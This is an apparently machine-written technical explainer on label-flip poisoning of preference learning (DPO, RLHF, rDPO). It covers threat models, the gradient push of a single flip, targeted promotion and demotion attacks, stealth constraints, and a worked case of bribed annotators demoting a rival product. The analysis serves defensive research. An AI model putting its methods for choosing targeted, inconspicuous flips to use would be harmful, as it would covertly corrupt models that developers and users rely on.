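# Why preference learning that tolerates random label errors can fail against an attacker who chooses which comparisons to flip

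## Preference comparisons and what one flipped label does

Preference learning trains a model on judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it to teach language models qualities that are hard to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. Any large collection of judgements contains mistakes, so researchers have designed training methods that still work when some labels are flipped at random. The guarantees for these methods rely on the flipped comparisons resembling the rest. An attacker who chooses which comparisons to flip can make the flipped ones differ from the rest, and the guarantees then no longer apply.

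### From comparisons to a training loss

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the preferred response. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three sources of comparisons. Developers of the most popular models pay professional annotators, often through data vendors. Some applications also show ordinary users two answers and ask which they like better. Teams new to the work often use a language model instead of people to judge the responses. Annotators commonly answer on a graded scale, but developers tend to train only on which response was preferred. A "chosen" response may still be poor, because the label only means that it was preferred to the other response.

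*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons, drawn from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Newer models are still trained with human rankings, and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes annotators ranking responses on criteria including clarity, creativity and instruction following. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open language model of that name, instead describes pairing responses with deliberately worse ones, so each pair's label followed from how it was built.

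A flip reverses a comparison's label but leaves the prompt and both responses unchanged. Its effect on training depends on how the loss uses the label.

Most methods get from labels to a loss through the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that someone prefers the first is

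$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. So the model already leaves room for honest labels that favour the lower-reward response: at a difference of 1, about one label in four. Flips come on top of these.

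The older way of using comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model first. This is a network $r_\phi$ that scores responses, and developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded labels most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

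A comparison adds little to this loss when the preferred response already scores well above the other, and a lot when it scores lower. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this stage.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the penalised problem. The best policy (the field's word for a model regarded as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

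$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss leaves a loss in the policy alone. Let $\rho_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The loss is then

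$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The comparisons that the current policy ranks most wrongly get the largest weight.

Most proofs about flips concern a simplified case, the log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta)$. Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numerical features and $\theta$ holds the trainable weights. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which introduced the rDPO correction for random flips, gives the example of a language model where $\psi$ is the output of the model with its last layer removed and $\theta$ is the weights of that last layer, so only the last layer is trained.

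### The push from one flip

Write $v_i = \psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)$ for the feature difference of comparison $i$: the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Let $b_i$ be the log of the ratio between the reference model's probabilities for the same two responses. In the log-linear case the quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss is then simply $z_i = \beta(\langle\theta,v_i\rangle - b_i)$, in the notation of Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The comparison contributes $-\log\sigma(z_i)$ to the loss and

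$$g_i = \beta\,(\sigma(z_i)-1)\,v_i$$

to its gradient. A flip swaps the two responses, which changes the sign of $v_i$ and of $b_i$, and so turns $z_i$ into $-z_i$. Since $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$,

$$g_i^{\text{flip}} = \beta\,(\sigma(-z_i)-1)(-v_i) = \beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,v_i, \qquad g_i^{\text{flip}}-g_i = \beta v_i.$$

The result does not depend on the parameters $\theta$. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three authors, first proved this for DPO.

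Both gradients depend on $\theta$ through $z_i$, and the table shows how this dependence disappears. It gives the contribution of one comparison, in units of $\beta v_i$, for a policy that ranks the pair against the original label, one that is indifferent, and one that agrees with that label.

| Current policy | $z_i$ | Gradient before the flip | Gradient after the flip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
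| Disagrees with the original label | −2 | −0.88 | +0.12 | +1 |
| Indifferent | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +1 |
| Agrees with the original label | +2 | −0.12 | +0.88 | +1 |

When the policy disagrees with the original label, a flip causes most of its damage by removing a strong correct signal. When the policy agrees, that signal is already weak, and the damage comes from the wrong signal the flip adds. The total damage is the same in every row.

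Each flip exerts a push of fixed size and direction on the parameters. Training moves parameters against the gradient, so the push acts along $-v_i$, away from the features of the response that people preferred and towards those of the response they rejected. Its size is $\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, so a flip matters more when the two responses are very different and hardly matters when they are nearly identical. The proofs assume feature vectors of length at most 1, which caps any single push at $2\beta$. If the loss is an average over $N$ comparisons, each push shrinks by a factor of $N$. How far a flip shifts the final trained model also depends on how strongly the remaining comparisons constrain the parameters.

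Flipping a set of labels changes the total gradient by the sum of the pushes from each flip, and anyone who has the features can calculate these pushes before training. When labels flip at random at rate $\varepsilon$, each comparison is equally likely to contribute, so the expected total is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the pushes over the whole dataset. A correction like rDPO can allow for this. An attacker can instead choose flips whose pushes point in similar directions, or add up to the change needed to reach a particular target. The total then has no particular relation to the dataset's average.

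The result is weaker when training changes more than the last layer, as it usually does. Yang and colleagues show that the same algebra works for any differentiable policy, including neural networks. The change in gradient is still exact, but $v_i$ is replaced by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. That difference depends on $\theta$, so the push changes direction and size during training. An attacker can still compute the pushes at one chosen setting of the parameters, using a backward pass through the network for each example, and may find flips that make that setting a stationary point of the poisoned loss. But training may not end up there, because the loss of a neural network can have many stationary points. The constant push is exact for the log-linear case and a local approximation for full fine-tuning.

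A flipped label affects reward models in much the same way. If the reward is linear in fixed features, the flip shifts the gradient of the reward-model loss by exactly $v_i$, without the factor $\beta$. The effect on the final language model is harder to predict, because reinforcement learning comes between the poisoned reward and that model.

### Why nobody can check a single label

Flipped labels are a bigger problem because even a careful reader may not find them. A flipped comparison contains the same text as before, so a filter for strange prompts or responses cannot detect the flip. Only the stated preference has changed, and an unusual preference does not prove tampering. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, because there is no ground truth to check a preference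 against.

Annotators disagree often enough that deliberately flipped labels can pass as honest disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual judgements from two public datasets. Annotators disagreed about the better response on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone had only a slight preference or none. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In samples of the disputed pairs, differences over length played a part in 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement came from individual taste or from prompts that could be read in more than one way.

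People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ChatGPT users chose between two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to stored personal details and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% of the time when it had been slight. The sample is small, and users could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 32% may not have been outright reversals.

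Still, the number shows how hard it would be to find flipped labels in an audit. Suppose an attacker has flipped 100 labels out of 10,000, and the auditor asks every annotator to judge the same comparisons again. If people repeat their original choice 68% of the time and reverse it otherwise, the second round will contradict 68 of the flipped labels and 3,168 of the honest ones. The attacker would have flipped about one in fifty of the contradicted labels.

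Some labels may not reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue from decades of survey research that people often answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. In their analysis of two feedback datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If the majority verdict depends that much on which annotators are included, it is an unreliable standard for judging any one label. They accept that people judge clear differences in quality more reliably.

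Asking several people about each pair gives some protection. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best with one another, and they dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. They report a kappa of 0.89 on the data that remained, and they also credit strict recruitment and quality control for this agreement. Such a rule would often exclude a lone dishonest annotator's judgement, but it also excludes honest minority views and doesn't prevent someone from changing the label after the votes are in.

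The exceptions are comparisons whose answer doesn't depend on opinion. Lambert's examples are a mathematics problem that only one response gets right and an instruction such as starting every sentence with the letter g. A short program can recheck those labels at any time, and a developer who has built pairs from deliberately worse responses can look up which was which. Developers have no such check for preferences about tone, length or tact, the qualities for which they most need human judgement.

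## State the threat: who picks the corrupted comparisons, and what they know

A claim that a training method tolerates 10% label noise is incomplete unless it specifies who or what flips the labels. Learning theorists have studied both accidental and deliberate corruption since the 1980s, mostly for classifiers that sort items into two classes. A preference comparison can be treated as the same kind of problem, where the item is the prompt with its two responses and the class is which response won.

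### Corruption models, from the weakest attacker to the strongest

Let $u$ be the text of a comparison (the prompt and both responses), $t(u)$ its honest label, $P$ the distribution of honest comparisons, and $n$ the number of comparisons in the dataset.

| Model | Definition | Example in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Chance reverses each label independently with the same probability $\varepsilon<1/2$ | A bug in the rating page swaps left and right for a random 5% of answers |
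| Massart noise | Chance reverses the label of $u$ with probability $\varepsilon(u)\le\varepsilon_{\max}<1/2$ | Tired annotators misjudge close pairs more often than clear ones, but are right more often than wrong on every pair |
| Huber contamination | The data come from $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$, and the attacker picks $Q$ | A random one in twenty slots goes to a dishonest vendor, who writes the prompt, both responses and the label |
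| Adversarial label noise | The attacker replaces $t$ by any labelling $g$ with $\Pr_{u\sim P}[g(u)\ne t(u)]\le\varepsilon$ | An attacker arranges in advance for every comparison about one drug to get the wrong label |
| Nasty noise | The attacker sees all $n$ honest records and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them | Someone with write access reads the finished dataset and changes the 500 records that help most |

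The first two rows involve no attacker. Massart noise fits preference data better than random flips do, because people find some pairs harder to compare than others. The Bradley–Terry model produces similar noise, because honest annotators pick the lower-reward response more often as the two rewards get closer. This rate approaches one half as the rewards approach a tie, so the fixed ceiling $\varepsilon_{\max}$ holds only if the dataset excludes near ties.

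*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls corruption noise when chance determines which records can be corrupted, and poisoning when an attacker with a fixed budget chooses them. In the table, this division falls between Huber contamination and adversarial label noise. A Huber attacker can put anything in the randomly selected slots but can't change the honest comparisons outside them. Under adversarial label noise and nasty noise, the attacker chooses which honest judgements to overwrite.

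The order of the table is only rough. A Huber attacker can invent new text and an attacker limited to labels cannot, so neither is strictly stronger. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) points out that nasty noise covers both. Its attacker also knows the honest rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm. Chosen flips are nasty noise restricted to labels, known as nasty classification noise, with a budget of $K=\varepsilon n$.

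### Why random flips average out and chosen flips do not

Suppose training picks, from some set of candidate rules, the rule $h$ that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Let $R(h)$ be the share of comparisons on which $h$ contradicts the honest label. Under random flips, $h$ disagrees with a recorded label in two situations: the label is intact and $h$ is wrong, or chance has flipped the label and $h$ is right. Adding the two gives

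$$(1-\varepsilon)R(h)+\varepsilon(1-R(h)) = \varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)R(h).$$

A rule with fewer true errors therefore always has fewer expected disagreements. Random flips squeeze the gaps between rules by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ and leave their order alone, so more data makes up for the damage. For a finite set $H$ of rules that includes the honest one, Diochnos gives a sufficient sample size of

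$$m \ge \frac{2}{\alpha^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

to get the error below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$. Compared with clean labels, this bound rises by a factor of about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at a rate of 40%. The cost is finite at every rate below one half. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy under such noise.

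Massart noise preserves less of the ranking of candidate rules. Each comparison $u$ that $h$ gets wrong adds $1-2\varepsilon(u)$ to its expected disagreements, instead of the constant $1-2\varepsilon$. That amount is still positive, so the honest rule has the fewest expected disagreements. But a rule whose errors fall on noisy comparisons can have fewer expected disagreements than a rule that makes fewer errors on clean ones. This matters when no candidate matches the honest rule exactly, as is usual for a trained model.

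Suppose chance selects each comparison independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and an attacker may record either label for the selected ones. Robert Sloan's theorem, which Diochnos proves in his survey, shows that the sample size above still suffices. If the attacker flips every selected label, the dataset is exactly the random-flip case. Each time the attacker leaves a selected label correct instead, the honest rule's disagreements with the data fall by one, and any other rule's fall by at most one. The honest rule's lead over a bad rule therefore stays the same or grows. So an attacker who can change only labels does no more damage than random flips when chance picks the comparisons.

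An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm than random errors at the same rate. Suppose one comparison in ten sets a blunt answer against a tactful one, and people either always prefer the blunt answer or always prefer the tactful one. If 5% of all labels were flipped at random, about 95% of the labels in this group would still be right. An attacker who can flip 5% of all labels can instead flip half of the labels in this group. The recorded labels then split evenly whichever answer people prefer, so the two cases produce the same data. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker corrupts it at the same rate. A learner that settles on one answer for the whole group is wrong on 10% of all comparisons in one of the two cases, which is twice the share the attacker flipped.

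*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) sets out this argument, which goes back to *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), the paper that introduced the model. Blanc also worked out how far a learner can lower the error floor if it can randomize its answers. The table gives the lowest error, measured against the honest labels, that any learner can guarantee, however much data it has.

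| Attack at rate $\varepsilon$ | Rule with fixed answers | Rule that may answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Any content, in slots that chance picks (malicious noise) | $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ | $\tfrac12\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ |
| Chosen flips | $2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Any content, in slots that the attacker picks (nasty noise) | $2\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac32\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon$ if the learner knows the distribution of honest texts |

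Malicious noise is closely related to Huber contamination, but the attacker also sees the earlier records. The learner's error has a floor even though chance picks which records are corrupted, because an attacker who writes the text can make all of those records about the same topic. An attacker who can change only labels must choose which comparisons to flip in order to concentrate the damage.

The figure of $2\varepsilon$ applies only when a single item makes up a sizeable share of the data, and preference datasets seldom repeat one comparison that often. With many distinct comparisons, a fixed rule can do about as well as a random one, for instance by answering "blunt" on an arbitrary half of the group. So $\varepsilon$ is the more realistic error floor for chosen flips, though ordinary training can do worse. Diochnos constructs a case where the learner sorts items into many small groups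 and adopts the majority label in each. An attacker who can flip slightly more than 5% of the labels overturns the majority in groups that add up to 10% of the data, and the trained rule is wrong on all of them.

Preference data can be easier to attack than these examples suggest, because honest annotators disagree. At a reward difference of 1, about 73 of 100 honest labels favour the better response. An attacker needs 23 flips to bring them to an even split, compared with 50 if everyone had agreed. In the example of the blunt and tactful answers, the attacker would need to flip 2.3% of the dataset instead of 5%.

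Chosen flips can also do very little under some conditions. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) studies linear classifiers on $d$-dimensional data where no item lies too close to the boundary between the classes, and where the items in each class spread almost evenly in all directions. An attacker who freely chooses a constant share of the labels to flip then has almost no effect on the trained classifier. Few feature vectors in such data point the same way, so the pushes from $k$ flips, each of length 1, sum to a length of only about $k/\sqrt d$, whereas aligned pushes would sum to $k$. An attacker who can replace whole records avoids this limit by writing records that align.

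The floor is thus a worst case, and a developer could in principle check whether their data are better than that. Preference data are unlikely to meet Talwar's conditions. If one response in most pairs is much longer than the other, the feature differences have a favoured direction. Talwar's proof also treats items too close to the boundary as corrupted, so disputed pairs count against the tolerance even without an attacker.

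### Whether it helps to see the data first

An attacker who picks which comparisons to corrupt may or may not have seen the dataset. A blind attacker commits to a plan beforehand, such as reversing every label about one drug, while a sighted attacker picks individual records after seeing the finished data. The sighted attacker is at least as strong, because they can ignore the data and carry out the blind plan. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) makes essentially this argument.

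Whether seeing the data helps an attacker depends on how the training method uses it. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes a contrived method where it helps enormously, because the output depends on whether the number of positive labels is a multiple of 100. A sighted attacker needs at most 50 flips to control the output, while a blind one can hardly influence it in a large sample. The paper also proves that sight adds essentially nothing against methods that use the data only through approximate averages. Gradient descent on the whole dataset also works through averages, which suggests that a sighted attacker on DPO gains little over a well-informed blind one.

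Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to all methods, provided more data is available. If a method needs $n$ records to withstand a blind attacker, it can withstand a sighted one by training on $n$ records drawn at random from a larger dataset that the attacker has corrupted. The attacker tuned the corruption to the full dataset, and the random draw disrupts that tuning. For label flips, the larger dataset needs on the order of $n^4/\tau^4$ records, where $\tau$ is how far the probability of any outcome may differ between the two attacks. With $n=1{,}000$, $n^4$ is already a trillion, so no preference dataset will satisfy the bound. Some increase is unavoidable in general. Blanc and Valiant describe a task, estimating how many of $N$ possible values a source produces, where the necessary sample rises from roughly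 $\sqrt N$ to roughly $N$ if an attacker who deletes records can see the data first.

They conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness. An attacker who cannot see the data still chooses which kinds of comparison to reverse, so secrecy does not make the flips random.

Choosing which records to corrupt is a separate advantage from seeing them. Blanc and colleagues showed that this choice adds little for an attacker who can also write content, provided the learning method must work for any distribution of texts. If a class of rules is efficiently learnable with error $\tau$ under malicious noise, it is learnable under nasty noise with error of about $\tau(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$. This is because removing honest records amounts to changing the distribution of texts, which such a method must already handle.

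For a method designed for one known distribution, the gap between an attacker who can only add records and one who can flip labels can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The construction that shows this hides a key in the labels. An attacker who can only add records leaves the original next to the record that contradicts it, so the learner can detect tampering with that part of the key. An attacker who flips the label leaves only a false record, with nothing to contradict it. Similarly, in preference data, an added contradiction gives one comparison two labels, while a flip leaves it with one.

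The gap shrinks to a factor of about two for methods in which a comparison and its reversed copy cancel out. An attacker can then match one flip by adding two reversed copies, the first to cancel the original and the second to take its place. The pair doesn't generally cancel in DPO, where it contributes $\beta(2\sigma(z_i)-1)v_i$ to the gradient. This term is zero when the policy favours one response over the other exactly as much as the reference model does, as at the start of training. Once the policy has moved away from those odds, the pair pulls it back towards them.

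### The other parts of a threat model

Wu and colleagues assume the attacker can change labels but can't add comparisons or rewrite responses, because the people who run the collection usually fix the prompts and responses beforehand. That assumption is reasonable for hired annotators, but it fails if users supply the prompts or an outside vendor delivers complete comparisons.

The attacker's budget can be expressed as a share of the dataset or as a number of flips. Random noise is naturally a share, since a buggy rating page spoils twice as many labels when the dataset doubles. Attackers are more often limited to a fixed number. Wu and colleagues mention the number of fake accounts someone can create, the number of devices their malware reaches and the money they have for bribes. A budget of 100 flips is 1% of 10,000 comparisons and 0.1% of 100,000, so a larger dataset helps against a fixed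 number of flips but not against a fixed share. Either figure can understate the threat when the attacker targets one topic. If only 200 of the 10,000 comparisons concern that topic, 100 flips can corrupt half of them.

In the strongest setting that Wu and colleagues consider, the attacker has the whole dataset and knows the reward model's architecture, but never the random numbers that initialise training. In weaker settings, the attacker doesn't know the architecture, or can see and change only part of the dataset. Secrecy offers little protection in theory, so a developer should have a specific reason for assuming a weaker setting.

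Goals differ more than the theory of error floors would suggest. An attacker may simply want a worse model, and the floors describe that case. Wu and colleagues study two narrower aims, promoting and demoting a set $C$ of target outcomes. In a promotion attack the attacker picks flips to maximise

$$\sum_{c\in C}\Pr_{a}\big[r_\phi(c)\ge r_\phi(a)\big],$$

where $a$ is a random alternative and $r_\phi$ the reward model trained on the flipped data. A demotion attack minimises the same sum. Their examples include a firm that wants a competitor's product to rank lower, and someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving vaccine information. More ambitious attackers try to steer the whole policy to parameters they have chosen, the aim that Yang and colleagues analyse for DPO. Others plant a trigger, a pattern that sets off bad behaviour when it appears in a prompt. A trigger attack needs the pattern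 to turn up when the model is in use, so Wu and colleagues treat it as a different threat.

The attacker's goal determines which guarantees are relevant. An attacker who wants the trained model to err about vaccines can succeed completely even if a proof limits the model's errors to 2% of comparisons, because all of those errors may concern vaccines.

Finally, the threat depends on whether the attacker needs the model to look normal afterwards. Wu and colleagues measure stealth by how much the attack lowers overall test accuracy. An attacker who needs to stay hidden has to leave most comparisons alone, which doesn't hinder the attack if the target is narrow. An attacker who only wants to spoil the model doesn't have this constraint.

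### A worked case: three bribed annotators

Suppose 100 annotators each judge 200 of 20,000 comparisons, with no overlap. A firm bribes three of the annotators to demote a rival's product. In 1,000 of the comparisons, only one response recommends that product, and honest annotators favour that response 73% of the time.

The attackers can change only labels, and at most 600 of them, or 3% of the dataset. They can read the comparisons they judge, but probably know little about the rest of the data or the model. Their goal is demotion, and they have to stay inconspicuous to keep their jobs. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the attack. If the trained model reversed its preference on every one of these product comparisons, its agreement with fresh honest labels would fall from 73% to 27% on those comparisons, but by only about 2.3 percentage points overall.

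How the comparisons reach the annotators matters far more. The table compares the annotators' options with random flips at the same 3% rate and with an insider who can make 600 changes to the finished file.

| Source of the corruption | Product comparisons affected | Recorded labels that favour the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% |
| Random flips at 3% | about 30 | 72% |
| Three annotators, comparisons assigned at random | about 30 | 71% |
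| Three annotators who pick their own comparisons | 600 | 29% |
| An insider who edits the finished file | 600 | 13% |

With random assignment, the annotators are in the position that Sloan's theorem describes, where they choose the labels but not which pairs they label. They can overturn the majority only on pairs where fewer than about 51.5% of honest annotators agree. If the platform lets people search for tasks or skip those they dislike, the same three people can use all their judgements on pairs involving the product and reverse the recorded preference. The insider does better still, because he or she can see which labels favour the product and flip only those, whereas the annotators use about 161 of their 600 judgements on pairs where an honest person would have rejected the product anyway.

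Random assignment therefore limits this attack considerably, but it does not make the flips uniform. The annotators have no reason to lie about anything except the product, so about 2% of the labels on that topic are reversed and none elsewhere. A correction such as rDPO assumes the same flip rate everywhere.

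## Check the assumption behind the standard correction for random flips

rDPO is a standard way to correct DPO for flipped labels, and its proof is short enough to check step by step. Chowdhury and colleagues assume random flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ that the developer knows. Three bribed annotators who lie about a single product do not fit that description. In practice the method has a broader reputation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for annotators' disagreements and mistakes in general, with an $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2.

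### A loss that is right on average

Let $L$ be the DPO loss of a comparison with its honest label, and $L'$ the loss of the same comparison with the label reversed. The developer sees only the recorded label, which may be either one. rDPO therefore computes the loss both ways, as recorded and reversed, and combines the two:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}}-\varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

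With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is the honest one, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it is the reverse. The average of $\hat L$ over these two cases is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L'-\varepsilon L}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L=L.$$

The two $L'$ terms cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. So on average, training on noisy labels with $\hat L$ is the same as training on unflipped labels with the DPO loss.

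The correction comes from work on classifiers. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) traces it to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and others, which dealt with label errors that depend on an item's class but not on the item. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most such methods require the error rates, and that estimating those rates requires clean labels, repeated labels or further assumptions.

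For DPO the correction has a simple form. Reversing a label changes the loss by $L'-L=z$, where $z$ is the quantity inside the logistic function, so

$$\hat L = L_{\text{recorded}}-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z_{\text{recorded}}.$$

rDPO is DPO plus a bonus for favouring the recorded winner, at the same rate for every comparison. DPO gives each comparison's gradient a weight between 0 and 1. rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every weight, which is 0.125 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.75 at $\varepsilon=0.3$. Flipped comparisons get the bonus too. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction on those comparisons. They argue that the method still helps because fewer than half of the labels flip, so the pushes in the right direction win on average.

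### The error bound and the experiments behind it

For a log-linear policy with $d$ trainable weights and $n$ comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained weights are, with high probability, within a distance of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

of the best ones. The full bound has further factors for the slope of the logistic function and for how well the comparisons cover the feature space. If the coverage is good, the error goes to zero as the dataset grows, at any flip rate below one half. Matching the accuracy of clean labels takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, the same factor as in Diochnos's bound for classifiers.

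When the data has poor coverage, their bound on the lost reward shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, improved the rate to $n^{-1/2}$. They call rDPO's model of corruption "strictly weaker" than their own, which lets an attacker choose which labels to flip.

The original 2024 experiments used small models. In one, GPT-2 Large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped each of 10,000 training labels with 40% probability. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with rDPO, matching DPO on clean labels. They also trained on Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, where nobody knows the true flip rate. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, rDPO raised the win rate of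 Llama-2-7B by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO.

Later tests suggest that the correction undoes only part of the damage, even from random flips. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 comparisons, with $\varepsilon$ set to the true flip rate. They measured win rates against a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so 50% means a full recovery.

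| Random flips | DPO | rDPO | Share of the loss that rDPO recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 85% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 59% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 35% |

*CompassDPO* (2026) reports the same pattern on safety data, where rDPO slowed the decline but performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. This is consistent with the theory, because for neural networks the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues includes a term that more data does not remove.

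### Where the proof needs random flips

The proof uses the assumption when it gives the two possible states of a recorded label the weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. These weights have to be the same for every comparison, whatever its text and whatever its honest label. Suppose instead that comparison $i$ flips with its own probability $\varepsilon_i$, while the developer still corrects with a single $\varepsilon$. The average then comes to

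$$L_i+\frac{\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z_i,$$

and the second term disappears only if $\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon$ (or if $z_i$ happens to be zero). Honest annotators already violate this condition. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call it "ungrounded" to assume that annotation errors have nothing to do with the content. An attacker violates it as far as possible, because $\varepsilon_i$ is 1 for the chosen comparisons and 0 for all others.

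The error bound also assumes that flips are random. It depends on a sum, evaluated at the best weights, in which each comparison contributes its feature difference times a residual. The residual is the recorded label (1 or 0) minus the probability of a 1 under the Bradley–Terry model with random flips. If the flips are random, the residuals are independent and average zero, so they mostly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of $n$. When an attacker chooses the flips, many residuals shift in a coordinated way, and the sum grows in proportion to the number of flips.

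The bound doesn't protect against an attacker, even though it holds "with high probability". That probability is over the random flips, so the bound can fail for a small fraction of draws, and an attacker can deliberately choose the flips in one of them.

### The same calculation for a fixed set of flips

For a log-linear policy, the effect of any particular set of flips can be written down exactly. Let $S$ be the set of $K$ comparisons that the attacker flips, $v_i$ the feature difference under the honest label, and $g_i$ the gradient of the honest DPO loss. A flip adds $\beta v_i$ to the gradient, whatever the parameters are. Putting this into the rDPO loss gives a gradient of

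$$g_i-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta v_i \;\;\text{(label intact)},\qquad g_i+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta v_i \;\;\text{(label flipped)}.$$

Summing over the dataset and subtracting the honest total leaves the error of the corrected gradient:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat g_i-\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i=\frac{\beta}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}v_i-\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\Big).$$

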